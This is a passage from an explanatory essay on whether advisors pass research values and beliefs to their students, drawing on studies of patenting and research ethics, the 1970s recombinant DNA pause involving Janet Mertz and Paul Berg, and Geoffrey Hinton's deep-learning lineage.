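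These rewards apply to every student, whatever example the advisor sets. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a 2024 analysis by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, who argue that scientists avoid risky research because their peers judge them on output, and even a sympathetic peer prefers a finished paper to an account of a bold project that failed. A student may admire a bold advisor and still choose the safe project, especially before getting a permanent job.

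### Can a bold lineage last?

Boldness might die out even if every student inherited it. O'Connor (2019) showed how in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, using a computer model of 100 laboratories, about half of them bold and half cautious. Cautious labs succeed in 80 per cent of their projects and earn one unit of credit for each success. Bold labs have fewer successes but earn more credit for each one. In each round, the model closes the oldest lab in a random sample. The lab with the most credit in another sample then places a student, who starts a new lab with the same attitude to risk.

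In one version, a bold success earns ten units. About a third of bold labs never succeed, the average one succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, and the best succeed 18 per cent of the time. The average bold lab therefore earns about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a cautious lab. Even so, bold and cautious labs took over equally often in repeated runs, because the most successful labs place students and the best bold labs earn up to 1.8 units a round. Fiercer competition for jobs made bold labs more likely to take over, although O'Connor notes that the model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly.

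The outcome also depends on whether students inherit their advisor's success rate. A student can continue an advisor's work documenting salamanders but can't simply repeat what Einstein did. When O'Connor set the reward for a bold success at seven units and gave each bold student a new, random success rate, cautious labs usually took over. When bold students were more likely to inherit their advisor's rate, bold labs took over more often.

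O'Connor built the model only to show that this could happen. Its assumption that students always copy their advisor's attitude to risk is much stronger than the Swedish evidence supports. But the model does show why a style of research can die out even when students resemble their advisors. In Lin and colleagues' data, generalists tended to train generalists but still became rarer over the twentieth century. They may have placed fewer students because they published less, as the model would suggest. Or it may have become harder to learn enough about several fields to contribute to them.

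## Do values pass from advisor to student?

People seldom write down their values, and their survey answers may be more flattering than their behavior. Researchers therefore tend to infer values from behavior. In the life sciences, one useful sign is whether a scientist takes out patents.

University scientists have long disagreed about whether they should patent their research. In 1974 Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method of cloning genes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how other scientists objected to individuals or institutions profiting from taxpayer-funded research. A university scientist who patents has either rejected that objection or isn't much bothered by it.

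### Patents and postdocs

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, followed 489 elite life scientists and found that those who had trained under a postdoc advisor with patents were more likely to patent their own work, with a hazard of patenting 69 per cent higher before any adjustment.

A hazard is the chance that something happens in a given period to a person it has not happened to yet. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of the scientists who had no patent, and whose advisors did not patent, took out their first. The figure for those whose advisors did patent would be about 3.4 per cent. After ten years, 18 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second would have a patent.

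Liu and colleagues expected this influence to come from the postdoc advisor rather than the doctoral one. Doctoral students in the life sciences are mostly still learning how to do research. Postdocs are about to run their own laboratories, and they are working out what kind of scientist to be while they watch their advisor run one.

The resemblance could still come from selection. To deal with this, Liu and colleagues relied on how people choose advisors. A young biologist looking for a postdoc thinks mainly about the research subject and the laboratory's location, but will also live for several years with habits and opinions of the advisor's that they never considered. Liu and colleagues call this partially deliberate matching. Resemblance in a trait that applicants ignored is much better evidence of influence than resemblance in a trait they chose on.

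The earlier example of bold and cautious advisors left out the share of students who had chosen a like-minded advisor. If students ignore boldness when choosing an advisor, half of them will end up with a like-minded one by chance. The conversion rate can then be calculated from how many students resemble their advisor at graduation. If 60 per cent of the bold advisor's students graduate bold, the advisor must have converted a fifth of the cautious ones.

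Much therefore depends on whether young scientists ignored patenting when they chose an advisor. To check, Liu and colleagues read 62 oral histories, long interviews with scientists from the sample about their careers, and found none who mentioned patenting as a reason for their choice. They also compared real pairs of advisor and postdoc with hypothetical pairs who could have worked together but did not, 12,775 pairs in all. The real pairs differed from the hypothetical ones mainly in scientific focus and geography.

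The oral histories are less conclusive than they seem, because a scientist looking back may have forgotten a minor motive or may prefer to remember choosing an advisor for the science. But the two checks support the same conclusion despite having different weaknesses.

### Adjusting for subject and place

Even if nobody chose an advisor because the advisor had patents, subject and place are related to patenting. Someone who joins a laboratory that develops antibody drugs, in a city full of biotechnology companies, is likely to patent whether or not the advisor does. Liu and colleagues adjusted for such differences by weighting.

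In an invented example, 80 of 100 postdocs in a drug-related subject train under advisors who patent, compared with 20 of 100 in a less practical subject. In both subjects, having a patenting advisor raises the share of postdocs who go on to patent by ten percentage points.

| | Advisor patents | Advisor does not patent |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-related subject | 80 people, 40% patent | 20 people, 30% patent |
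| Less practical subject | 20 people, 20% patent | 80 people, 10% patent |
| Both subjects, unweighted | 36% patent | 14% patent |
| Both subjects, weighted | 30% patent | 20% patent |

The unweighted gap is 22 points, more than twice the true effect, because most people with patenting advisors work in the drug-related subject. Weighting corrects this by counting people more heavily if their type of advisor was unusual for someone in their position. Postdocs in the drug-related subject had an 80 per cent chance of a patenting advisor, so each of the 80 who had one counts as 1.25 people (1 divided by 0.8), and each of the 20 who did not counts as five (1 divided by 0.2). Every group in the table then stands for 100 people, and the gap falls to the correct ten points.

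In the real data, weighting raised the estimated effect above 69 per cent. If the resemblance had come from the traits that Liu and colleagues recorded, weighting should have lowered the estimate, as it does in the example. An analysis with an instrumental variable also pointed to influence. The direction of the weighted estimate is more trustworthy than its exact size, because weighting can give a few people in unusual positions a lot of weight.

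Motives that people would describe as scientific remain a difficulty. A biologist who badly wants to see research turned into medicine may choose a laboratory for its subject, say so in an interview, and never think about patents. That biologist would still be more likely than others to end up with a patenting advisor and to patent later. Matching on subject accounts for some of this, but two people can work on the same protein for different reasons.

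It is also unclear how much of what advisors passed on was a value. Patenting takes know-how, such as recognising which results a company might want and knowing when to delay publication. Postdocs who already had no objection to patents might simply have learned how to get one. Liu and colleagues write that postdocs adopted their advisor's orientation towards commercial science, a description that covers both values and know-how. The study is still some of the best evidence that advisors pass on more than scientific subjects and skills.

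### Entrepreneurs as mentors

*Social Influence in Career Choice*, by Eesley and Wang, avoids the problem of students choosing their own mentors. It studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who was either an entrepreneur or a non-entrepreneur. Students assigned an entrepreneur were more likely to go on to an entrepreneurial career.

The mentors made students more likely to join young companies, but not to found them. A mentor can make joining a start-up easier in a few conversations, by describing the work and offering introductions. Founding one probably requires a stronger commitment. The mentors may therefore have passed on information and contacts more than enthusiasm for entrepreneurship, although founders are rare enough that a small effect on them would be hard to detect.

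The influence was strongest among students whose parents were not entrepreneurs, presumably because the others had already learned at home much of what such a mentor could tell them. In the Swedish study, too, students resembled their supervisors less in their attitude to risk if they also had mentors outside the laboratory, so an advisor seems to matter most when the student has no other example to follow.

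Everyone in the experiment had joined a class on entrepreneurship, so the students were probably open to starting a business. That makes it less certain that an advisor could have the same effect on a student who disliked business. But a class mentor plays a much smaller part in a student's life than a doctoral advisor does, which makes it more impressive that the mentors affected careers at all.

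### Mentoring and misbehaviour

Honesty is a more obvious value for advisors to have a duty to pass on. In *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research*, Anderson and colleagues (2007) used a 2002 survey of publicly funded American biomedical and social scientists, which 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career researchers answered. The survey covered eight categories of problematic behaviour, including the handling of data, the use of funds and cutting corners.

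Among early-career researchers, the results depended on what the mentors had talked about:

| Kind of mentoring | Odds of problematic behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Lower |
| Research | Lower |
| Personal matters | Lower |
| Financial issues | Higher |
| Professional survival | Higher |

A mentor who explains how to survive in science may teach a student to put survival first. But researchers who were already struggling for money or a job would have had more reason to ask for such advice, and more temptation to cut corners. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Anderson and colleagues controlled for gender, field and type of degree, but not for how desperate the researchers were.

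Formal courses did no better than mentoring. Early-career researchers who had received training in research ethics were more likely to report problems with data. The courses may have taught them to recognise misconduct in things that others did without thinking, or universities may have provided training where problems were already common. Among mid-career researchers, a combination of separate ethics courses and ethics teaching within other courses was associated with fewer problems in three of the eight categories, and ethics mentoring with fewer in one.

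The survey relied on researchers to report their own misbehaviour, and about half of those approached did not reply. It compared eight categories of behaviour with several kinds of training and mentoring, so a few of the associations may be due to chance. Still, the survey gives a reason to doubt that more contact with a mentor is always good for a student's ethics.

Some students may also learn too little from their advisors to pick up their values. In *Researchers' perceptions of research misbehaviours*, academics in Amsterdam placed insufficient supervision among the most damaging kinds of misbehaviour in every field.

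### Janet Mertz and the monkey virus

None of these studies deals with fear of what a technology might do. The best-documented case of that fear is the early history of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own experiments because they thought the results might be dangerous. Janet Mertz, a doctoral student, was involved from the beginning.

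Mertz had doubts about genetic engineering before she met her advisor. As an undergraduate at MIT, she took a class with the biologist Ethan Signer, who discussed how people might use gene manipulation for medicine, eugenics or war. Yi thinks these discussions influenced Mertz deeply. Her doubts could also have come from others there, since many scientists in Boston then opposed the Vietnam War and worried about military and commercial uses of their work.

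She arrived at Stanford in September 1970, considered three professors, and in December joined the laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg. In an interview for Loydall's *A Sticky Situation*, she explained that his project combined her interests in viruses, in how they transform cells and in how higher organisms control their genes. This is a good example of partially deliberate matching, because she gave scientific reasons for her choice and did not include Berg's attitude to the dangers of genetic engineering among them.

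The project concerned SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. Berg's postdoc David Jackson was trying to join its DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Mertz was to put the combined ring into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. If the bacteria copied the virus's genes, she could grow altered versions of those genes and study what each did. She had reservations, but she thought that the work might help cancer research and that it was still a long way from changing people's genes.

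Mertz knew little about growing animal cells. In March 1971 Berg wrote to Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, to recommend her for his summer course. During a discussion of laboratory safety at the course in June, Mertz described what she planned to do.

Pollack was appalled. In the DNA Learning Center's *Bridging evolutionary barriers, Robert Pollack*, he recalls wondering whether the bacterium might settle in someone's gut and cause colon tumours. He told Mertz the experiment was dangerous, then telephoned Berg to say the same.

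Berg told the magazine Discover that he was annoyed at first and told his caller to go to hell, but later decided he could not be sure the experiment was safe. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, writes that between these two reactions Berg discussed the matter with friends and colleagues, and that summer presented his plans at a school for young scientists in Sicily. About 80 people there drank beer and argued until midnight about whether anyone should do such things. Berg would rather have talked about health hazards, but hardly got a chance to speak.

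Berg had stopped the work by the end of 1971. Yi dates this to the winter, after Berg had consulted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had experience of safety discussions about biological and chemical weapons. Mertz writes, in notes that accompany her papers at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, that Berg's laboratory agreed to stop in the autumn. By then she had told Berg that she no longer wanted to do the experiment.

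Some details of the story changed as people retold it. In the DNA Learning Center's *Outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*, Berg says Mertz told the course that they had made the first recombinant. But Jackson joined the two pieces of DNA after the course, in October 1971 according to Yi. Pollack was therefore objecting to a plan, which makes it easier to understand why Berg thought he was overreacting.

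### Who changed Berg's mind?

Berg saw no real danger in the experiment when Mertz began it, so he did not teach her to worry about it. The warning came in a call from a peer, Pollack, and it reached Berg because Mertz had described the project to someone outside the laboratory. Her refusal to continue may have added to the pressure on Berg. If so, the student influenced her advisor, which could also happen between AI researchers and their students. But the historical sources give far more weight to Pollack's call than to anything Mertz said to Berg.

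Pollack also changed Mertz's mind. She had worried about eugenics and the engineering of human beings, but she recalled that she had not seriously considered the danger of infection. After the course she worried about both. She later said she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

Berg adopted only the second of these worries. When he helped organise the main conference on the subject in 1975, the planners considered inviting Signer and decided not to. The biologist David Baltimore opened the meeting and ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses.

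In March 1977 Berg and Signer appeared on American television to argue about recombinant DNA. Berg defended the research and was by then fighting proposals to regulate it by law. Signer said the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". That month, Mertz told an interviewer that society, rather than scientists, should decide whether a discovery was to society's benefit.

Mertz had spent nearly five years in Berg's laboratory, but on this question she was closer to Signer, who had taught her as an undergraduate. She may have taken Signer's class because she already leaned toward his views. Her own views were also less settled than they appear in the interview. In November 1973 she had written to a scientist at MIT about a successful cloning experiment and added, "Think of the possibilities."

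### Two students of the same advisor

Mertz gave up a lot by pausing. In the spring of 1972 she found that a single enzyme cuts DNA so the ends stick together again. This made recombinants easy to produce, with two enzymes instead of the six that Jackson had used. She made some in June and believes she could probably have cloned them in bacteria then, six months before Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who became known for gene cloning, began their experiments. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried cloning them, she said she had destroyed the material in a steam steriliser. She wrote her dissertation on other ways of studying the virus.

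Berg's student John Morrow had seen Mertz give up her experiment, but in 1973 he joined Cohen and Boyer to clone frog DNA in bacteria. Berg did not know about it until they had finished, and was upset. He had already chaired a conference on the hazards of this kind of work, at the Asilomar centre in California in January 1973, where he told the attendees that failing to at least define the hazards would be "to play Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own.

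Morrow chose a frog gene partly because it was much less likely than a tumour virus to raise safety concerns. So he seems to have accepted the narrow rule against cloning tumour genes without sharing Mertz's wish to avoid the technique altogether, although the two were academic siblings in the same laboratory at the same time and had heard the same arguments.

Morrow was closer to his advisor on patents. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. When Stanford's lawyers asked Morrow in 1975 to sign away any claim to the cloning method, he refused and asked how anyone could patent work that public money had mostly paid for. He also asked why they had not named him as an inventor, so principle was not his only motive.

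### How the pause spread

The concern then spread through meetings and letters, mostly between people who were not advisor and student. At a conference in June 1973, Boyer announced that he and Cohen had copied recombinant DNA in bacteria. This alarmed some attendees, and younger scientists raised wider social questions. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a panel of experts, which Berg came to lead.

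In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under four levels of containment, with the lowest for work such as putting frog genes in bacteria and the highest for work such as putting cancer genes in a human virus.

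Signing a letter didn't always reflect a lasting conviction. Watson soon called himself a "jackass" for signing and wanted the pause lifted with or without rules. Many scientists had probably never held strong views on the subject. Berg recalled that people used to phone him for materials for alarming experiments and, when he asked, turned out not to have thought about the risks.

Once the National Institutes of Health had turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded, new students would learn containment as part of the job, whatever their advisors thought about the dangers. Training in a particular lineage mattered less, as it did for Feynman diagrams after they reached the textbooks. But rules did not fully replace conviction. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them during the race to clone the insulin gene.

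### Practice and opinion

A postdoc can watch an advisor patent an invention, check a result twice, or quietly drop an awkward measurement. In *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices*, one researcher described how juniors reason about such things: "my supervisor does this, why I should not do this also." The habit may pass on even if the advisor says nothing about it or recommends the opposite.

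Instruction without example seems to be weaker. In *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, 54 per cent of a group of American graduate fellows thought their formal training in research integrity had not affected them. But about 45 per cent felt better prepared to deal with ethical problems, and either group may misjudge what changed its behaviour.

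Opinions can pass quickly from one person to another. Mertz took in Pollack's argument during a three-week course, and Berg came round to it within months. But an opinion is less likely than a practice to follow an academic lineage, because a student can get an argument about the dangers of a technology from a lecture, a newspaper or a colleague's phone call. Few people other than an advisor can show a student, day after day, how a laboratory handles a doubtful result or a valuable discovery.

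Students therefore probably pick up most readily the habits that they see often and that make their careers easier, such as patenting. They are probably less likely to learn to refuse a promising experiment, because an advisor may do this only once in a lifetime, and a student who copies it can lose a discovery to someone else, as Mertz did.

This is an inference from studies that measured different things in different people, and one historical case can't settle it. Liu and colleagues did not ask advisors what they thought of patents, so their results can't show whether a scientist who approved of patenting but never did it would have influenced their students. A direct test would record both the advisor's opinion and conduct, and check which better predicted what the student did ten years later.

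## Who trained whom in deep learning, and did belief in neural networks pass down the line?

For most of the period between 1970 and 2010, most AI researchers considered neural networks a dead end, so the few students who took them up were risking their careers. Some of those students are now among the most famous people in AI, and many of them trained with one another. That makes deep learning a good field for studying whether advisors can pass a risky belief on to their students.

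The main rival for much of that time was symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as symbols and write explicit rules for reasoning with them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections, cannot do some very simple things, such as telling whether two inputs are the same. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good way to train them. By the mid-1980s several groups had invented one, called backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the network's error to calculate how much to adjust each connection. Interest in neural networks revived, then fell again from about 1995, when other methods with tidier mathematics did at least as well on the small datasets of the day. It returned for good around 2012.

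### The family tree

| Researcher | Doctorate | Early work with others | Some students and postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Edinburgh, with Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Postdoc in San Diego with Donald Norman and David Rumelhart | Radford Neal, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Ilya Sutskever; LeCun as a postdoc |
| Yann LeCun | Paris, with Maurice Milgram | Postdoc with Hinton, then Bell Labs | Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato |
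| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal, with Renato De Mori | Postdoc with Michael Jordan, then Bell Labs with LeCun | Ian Goodfellow, Pascal Vincent |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Munich | Led his own groups in Munich and Lugano | Sepp Hochreiter, Alex Graves |
| Michael Jordan | San Diego, with Rumelhart | Wrote a paper with Hinton in 1991 | Andrew Ng, who trained Pieter Abbeel |

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Each had a different doctoral advisor in a different country. When they won, GeekWire listed the ties between them. LeCun was Hinton's postdoc, LeCun and Bengio worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, and all three belonged to a programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian institute that pays for researchers at different universities to work together.

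Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists CIFAR fellowships from 1987, when he moved to Toronto, to 1998, and from 2004 to 2014. He directed CIFAR's programme on neural computation and perception from 2004 to 2013, according to the Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton*. LeCun and Bengio later ran it together. This support mattered because there was little elsewhere. In 2007, after the main machine learning conference turned down its work, the group held its own meeting nearby and bused people there.

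All three had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, so CIFAR can't have given them their belief in the subject, but it kept them in touch and helped them carry on. In this it was more like the institute in Princeton where Dyson's fellow postdocs learned Feynman diagrams from one another than like a line of advisors and students.

Hinton and LeCun are the only two of the three with a direct training tie, and even their shared belief in neural networks probably owes a lot to selection. LeCun published his own version of backpropagation in 1985, about two years before he joined Hinton's group. Hinton may have taught him a great deal, but LeCun already believed in neural networks when he arrived.

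Other people who hadn't trained with Hinton also kept working on neural networks. In 1997, Schmidhuber and Hochreiter published the long short-term memory network, a design that can retain information over long sequences. It later became standard in speech recognition and translation. Graves took his doctorate with Schmidhuber, then went to Toronto as Hinton's postdoc. So belief in neural networks survived in at least two places, and people who already held it moved between them.

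In Jordan's line, interest in neural networks lapsed and later returned. Jordan worked on them in the 1980s but became better known for other statistical methods. Ng's doctorate with him was on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and Abbeel's doctorate with Ng was on teaching helicopters to fly themselves. Ng took up deep learning in earnest around 2010, and Abbeel followed a few years later. By then its results were improving and much of the field was adopting it, so Abbeel could have learned about it without an advisor.

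The online records for all these people are sparse. The Academic Tree's *Geoffrey E. Hinton* page lists only Longuet-Higgins and Norman as his mentors. It omits Rumelhart, although Hinton told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that getting on well with Rumelhart "made a huge difference". The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yoshua Bengio* page lists ten students of his and none of theirs, which is far too few.

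### Hinton and his own advisor

Hinton's own advisor thought neural networks were a mistake. He had not always thought so, which makes the case more useful.

Hinton became interested in the brain at school in about 1966, when a friend suggested that it might spread each memory over many cells, like a hologram. He studied several subjects at Cambridge, worked as a carpenter, and in 1972 went to Edinburgh for a doctorate with Longuet-Higgins. Longuet-Higgins was an eminent chemist who had switched to neural networks at about 40 and published work on how they could store memories. At about the time Hinton arrived, he read a thesis by Terry Winograd, who had written a program that could follow typed instructions about moving coloured blocks. The thesis helped persuade Longuet-Higgins that symbolic AI was the right approach, and he gave up on neural networks.

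Hinton had chosen a like-minded advisor, who then changed his mind. Hinton didn't change his, as he should have if advisors generally pass on their convictions, and the two argued for about five years. In an interview with Galanos (2024) about AI at Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that many of their meetings were shouting matches. He kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make his networks work in six months, and when the six months were up he would ask for another six.

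Unlike Hinton, three of Longuet-Higgins's other students kept to the approach he favoured when they worked with him, which fits the idea that advisors influence their students. Richard Power and Mark Steedman, who overlapped with Hinton, both worked on symbolic AI. David Willshaw, who had worked with Longuet-Higgins on memory networks before Longuet-Higgins changed his mind, stayed with neural networks and later moved into neuroscience. Four people are too few to prove much, and Power and Steedman may have preferred symbolic AI anyway.

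Hinton did keep some things from his advisor, including the saying "reading rots the mind". Longuet-Higgins thought a researcher should work out how to solve a problem before looking up how others had solved it. Hinton still works this way, though he told Galanos that it isn't really advisable. He also said that it "fits naturally with my personality", so even here Longuet-Higgins may have encouraged a habit Hinton already had.

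Hinton also picked up a problem that Longuet-Higgins had left behind. Before changing his mind, Longuet-Higgins had worked with Willshaw and Peter Buneman to find a condition that a set of yes-or-no variables must meet if it has any structure to find. Hinton says that hearing about this, from either Willshaw or Buneman, started him thinking about hidden units, which sit between a network's input and its output. Hidden units are hard to train because the training data doesn't specify what they should do, a problem that backpropagation eventually solved. So an advisor's old work can influence a student through colleagues, even after the advisor has stopped believing in it.

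Another of Hinton's research problems came from Steve Isard, in effect a postdoc in the group, who took over much of the supervision because Hinton and Longuet-Higgins got on so badly. Hinton had planned a system that would learn language. Isard suggested something simpler, such as recognising handwritten characters, and Hinton worked on that problem for many years. One of his students, Christopher Williams, wrote a 1994 thesis on handprinted digits. The problem passed from Isard to Hinton to Williams, but the Academic Tree doesn't list Isard among Hinton's mentors.

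Almost all of this comes from Hinton, speaking some 50 years later and after he had won the argument, so he might well remember more opposition than there was. He first told Galanos that everybody at Edinburgh except Willshaw thought neural networks were a waste of time, but near the end he added that Aaron Sloman, a visiting fellow, had taken him seriously. He also told Mitchell that Longuet-Higgins was very helpful in the end.

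Tolerant people who disagreed with Hinton seem to have mattered as much as his allies. He suspects that Longuet-Higgins kept him on only because Longuet-Higgins and Hinton's father were both Fellows of the Royal Society. At Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, thought neural networks were probably nonsense but wanted the department to have one person working on them in case he was wrong.

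### The theses of 38 students

*Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*, from the University of Toronto, lists 38 people who graduated between 1987 and 2016, with their thesis titles. If Hinton passed on his belief in neural networks, the topics they worked on should reflect it.

The table below sorts the titles by the words they contain. A title names neural networks if it contains "neural", "neurally", "connectionist" (an older word for the approach), "Boltzmann" (after the Boltzmann machine, a type of network that Hinton helped invent) or "deep". It names a related idea if it contains "distributed", "competitive", "contrastive" or "parallel constraint satisfaction", which all refer here to ideas from neural network research. The last column applies the first rule to the journal papers in Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to June 2015.

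| Years | Theses | Name neural networks | Name a related idea | Neither | Hinton's papers that name neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 19 |
| 1995–2007 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 of 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 of 18 |
| Total | 38 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 24 of 69 |

Sixteen of the 38 titles name neural networks, and 24 name either neural networks or a related idea. Counting titles misses some students who worked on neural networks. David Ackley's thesis was on "genetic hillclimbing", for example, but he had already published with Hinton on Boltzmann machines. At least six of the 14 students in the "neither" column wrote papers with Hinton whose titles meet the first rule, which brings the total to 30 of 38. The other eight may have used neural networks as well.

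We would expect this much overlap if students chose Hinton because they wanted to work on neural networks, since few other professors would supervise such a thesis. But The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) describes him recruiting graduate students by convincing them that neural networks weren't a lost cause. If so, Hinton influenced some of them before they enrolled. A study that measured students' beliefs on their first day would attribute that influence to selection and understate how much he changed them.

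The middle row covers the years when neural networks were out of favour. Only one of its 11 theses named them, Radek Grzeszczuk's on computer animation, which he wrote with a second advisor. Hinton's own papers showed a similar decline. The share that named neural networks fell from about half to a sixth over the same period, as he turned to statistical methods for training models with hidden parts. The shares of theses and papers naming neural networks both rose again after 2007.

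Students may have followed Hinton's interests from year to year, as the students in Koschnick's study followed those of the fellows at Oxford. However, Hinton wrote many of these papers with the same students, so the two sets of titles aren't independent. All of them also faced the same reviewers, who were wary of neural networks. Some people probably kept doing similar research but left "neural networks" out of their titles, so we can't tell from a thesis title whether a student had lost faith in the approach or was just being careful.

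### Those who left and those who stayed

Some of Hinton's students moved to other methods because of what they had learned about neural networks. In his 1994 thesis, Neal proved that, under certain assumptions, a network with infinitely many hidden units behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new value from known ones, giving more weight to similar cases. Gaussian processes are easier to analyse than networks, so some people wondered why they should use the network at all. Carl Rasmussen compared Gaussian processes with other methods in his 1996 thesis, and in 2006 he and Williams published the standard textbook on them. Neal became known mainly for his work on statistical sampling.

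Three of Hinton's students thus influenced one another, and the result drew at least two of them away from the work he was best known for. All three kept his interest in how machines learn, and arguably his taste for hard mathematical problems about learning, but they did not stick with his bet on neural networks.

Richard Szeliski never really joined the work on neural networks. His 1988 thesis, co-advised by Hinton and the vision researcher Takeo Kanade, was on uncertainty in computer vision, and he went on to write a leading textbook on computer vision. But Hinton told Mitchell that a former student called Rick, evidently Szeliski, had told him in about 2006 that graphics processors, the chips that draw images in video games, would suit neural networks. They made programs run about 30 times as fast, and in 2009 Hinton advised an audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers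 to buy them.

Salakhutdinov, Sutskever and George Dahl stayed with neural networks. Salakhutdinov's thesis was on deep generative models, networks that learn to produce data like the examples they have seen. He later became a professor at Toronto and co-advised two of the last students on the list with Hinton, his own former advisor. Dahl and another student, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed in 2009 that neural networks could beat the existing technology at one part of speech recognition, and the speech groups at Google, IBM and Microsoft soon switched to them. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI.

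Timing may explain why these three stayed with neural networks and Neal, Rasmussen and Szeliski left, even if all six absorbed Hinton's conviction equally. The three who left graduated between 1988 and 1996, and a young researcher who wanted a job in 1996 had good reasons to work on something else. The others graduated between 2009 and 2015, when neural networks were starting to succeed, and by 2015 working on them had become the better way to get a job.

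Researchers who kept working on neural networks while the approach was out of favor are better evidence of conviction. David Plaut, who graduated in 1991, kept using connectionist models to study reading and brain damage. But this was easier for him than it would have been for a computer scientist, because psychologists never gave up on such models as much as computer scientists did.

### A shared taste

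People usually describe what Hinton passed on as something broader than a method. It includes persistence when most of the field disagrees. He told Galanos that he looks for problems where "everybody else is doing it wrong". It also includes using the brain as a guide. When he designed his first large program, in 1973, he refused to let the network copy its own neurons to keep track of an interrupted task, because real brains can't do that.

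Sutskever described his own taste in very similar terms in November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what research taste is. He said he is guided by "an aesthetic of how AI should be", which comes from thinking about people in the right way. For example, he thinks the brain's folds probably don't matter but its neurons do, because there are so many of them. He wants an idea to combine beauty, simplicity and "correct inspiration from the brain". One of his examples is the distributed representation, in which many units together stand for each thing. Hinton had promoted this idea since the early 1980s, and three of his students had put it in their thesis titles.

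Sutskever said that the more of these qualities an idea has, the more a researcher can trust a "top-down belief" in it. This belief keeps a researcher going when experiments fail. An experiment may fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and someone who always trusts the result will give up on good ideas because of bugs in the code.

A little arithmetic shows what such a belief can do and where it should give out. Suppose a researcher is 80 per cent sure of an idea. If the idea is right, an experiment still fails 60 per cent of the time because of bugs or slow computers, and if it is wrong, an experiment fails 95 per cent of the time. After one failure the researcher should be

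0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 72 per cent

sure. After three failures the figure is 50 per cent, and after five it is 29 per cent. A colleague who started out 20 per cent sure falls to about 14 per cent after the first failure and probably wouldn't run the second experiment.

A student could therefore inherit both a strong initial belief that neural networks will work (the 80 per cent) and a sense of how often a network fails for uninteresting reasons and how to tell when that has happened (the 60 per cent). The second is tacit knowledge, and an advisor who has trained networks for decades is an excellent source of it. Hinton told Galanos that every time he found a new way to display what was going on inside a network, he discovered that he had been wrong about what was happening there. In the lean years only a handful of laboratories could get large networks to train well. Outsiders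 who tried and failed had some reason to conclude that the method was no good, like people who built a gas laser from the published design and found that it didn't work.

This may best explain why training with a believer mattered so much. It also makes the students' faith look less like loyalty, since they had seen networks work when other people couldn't get them to work.

The resemblance between Sutskever and Hinton does not show that Sutskever got his taste from Hinton. Sutskever was speaking for himself, said that other people work differently, and did not say in this part of the interview where he got his aesthetic. He may have sought out Hinton because he already thought that way.

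Persistence also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Hinton was right about neural networks in general, but in the 1980s he was wrong about which method would make them succeed. He thought Boltzmann machines were a much better idea than backpropagation, and he withdrew from a set of books on neural networks shortly before publication, partly because backpropagation was their main subject. He now calls this a mistake, and describes Boltzmann machines as a great idea "that never worked that well".

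### AlexNet and faith in larger networks

The third part of the taste people associate with this lineage is confidence that bigger networks, with more data and computing power, will do better. The history suggests that Hinton did not simply hand down this confidence.

According to Hinton, he and his colleagues thought in the mid-1980s that backpropagation could solve almost anything, given enough training data. When progress stalled, they did not realise that they mainly lacked data and computing power. In his best-known demonstration at the time, a network learned the relationships in two family trees from 104 examples. He compares it with today's language models, which learn from something like a trillion.

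The breakthrough came in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled. Programs had to identify the main object in each picture and could make five guesses. Hinton told Mitchell that Sutskever realized a neural network trained with backpropagation would win easily, and wanted another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to build one. "I didn't really want to work on it," Hinton said. Krizhevsky wrote unusually fast code and ran it on two graphics processors in his bedroom. Sutskever helped design the network, and Hinton contributed several ideas, including dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one unit.

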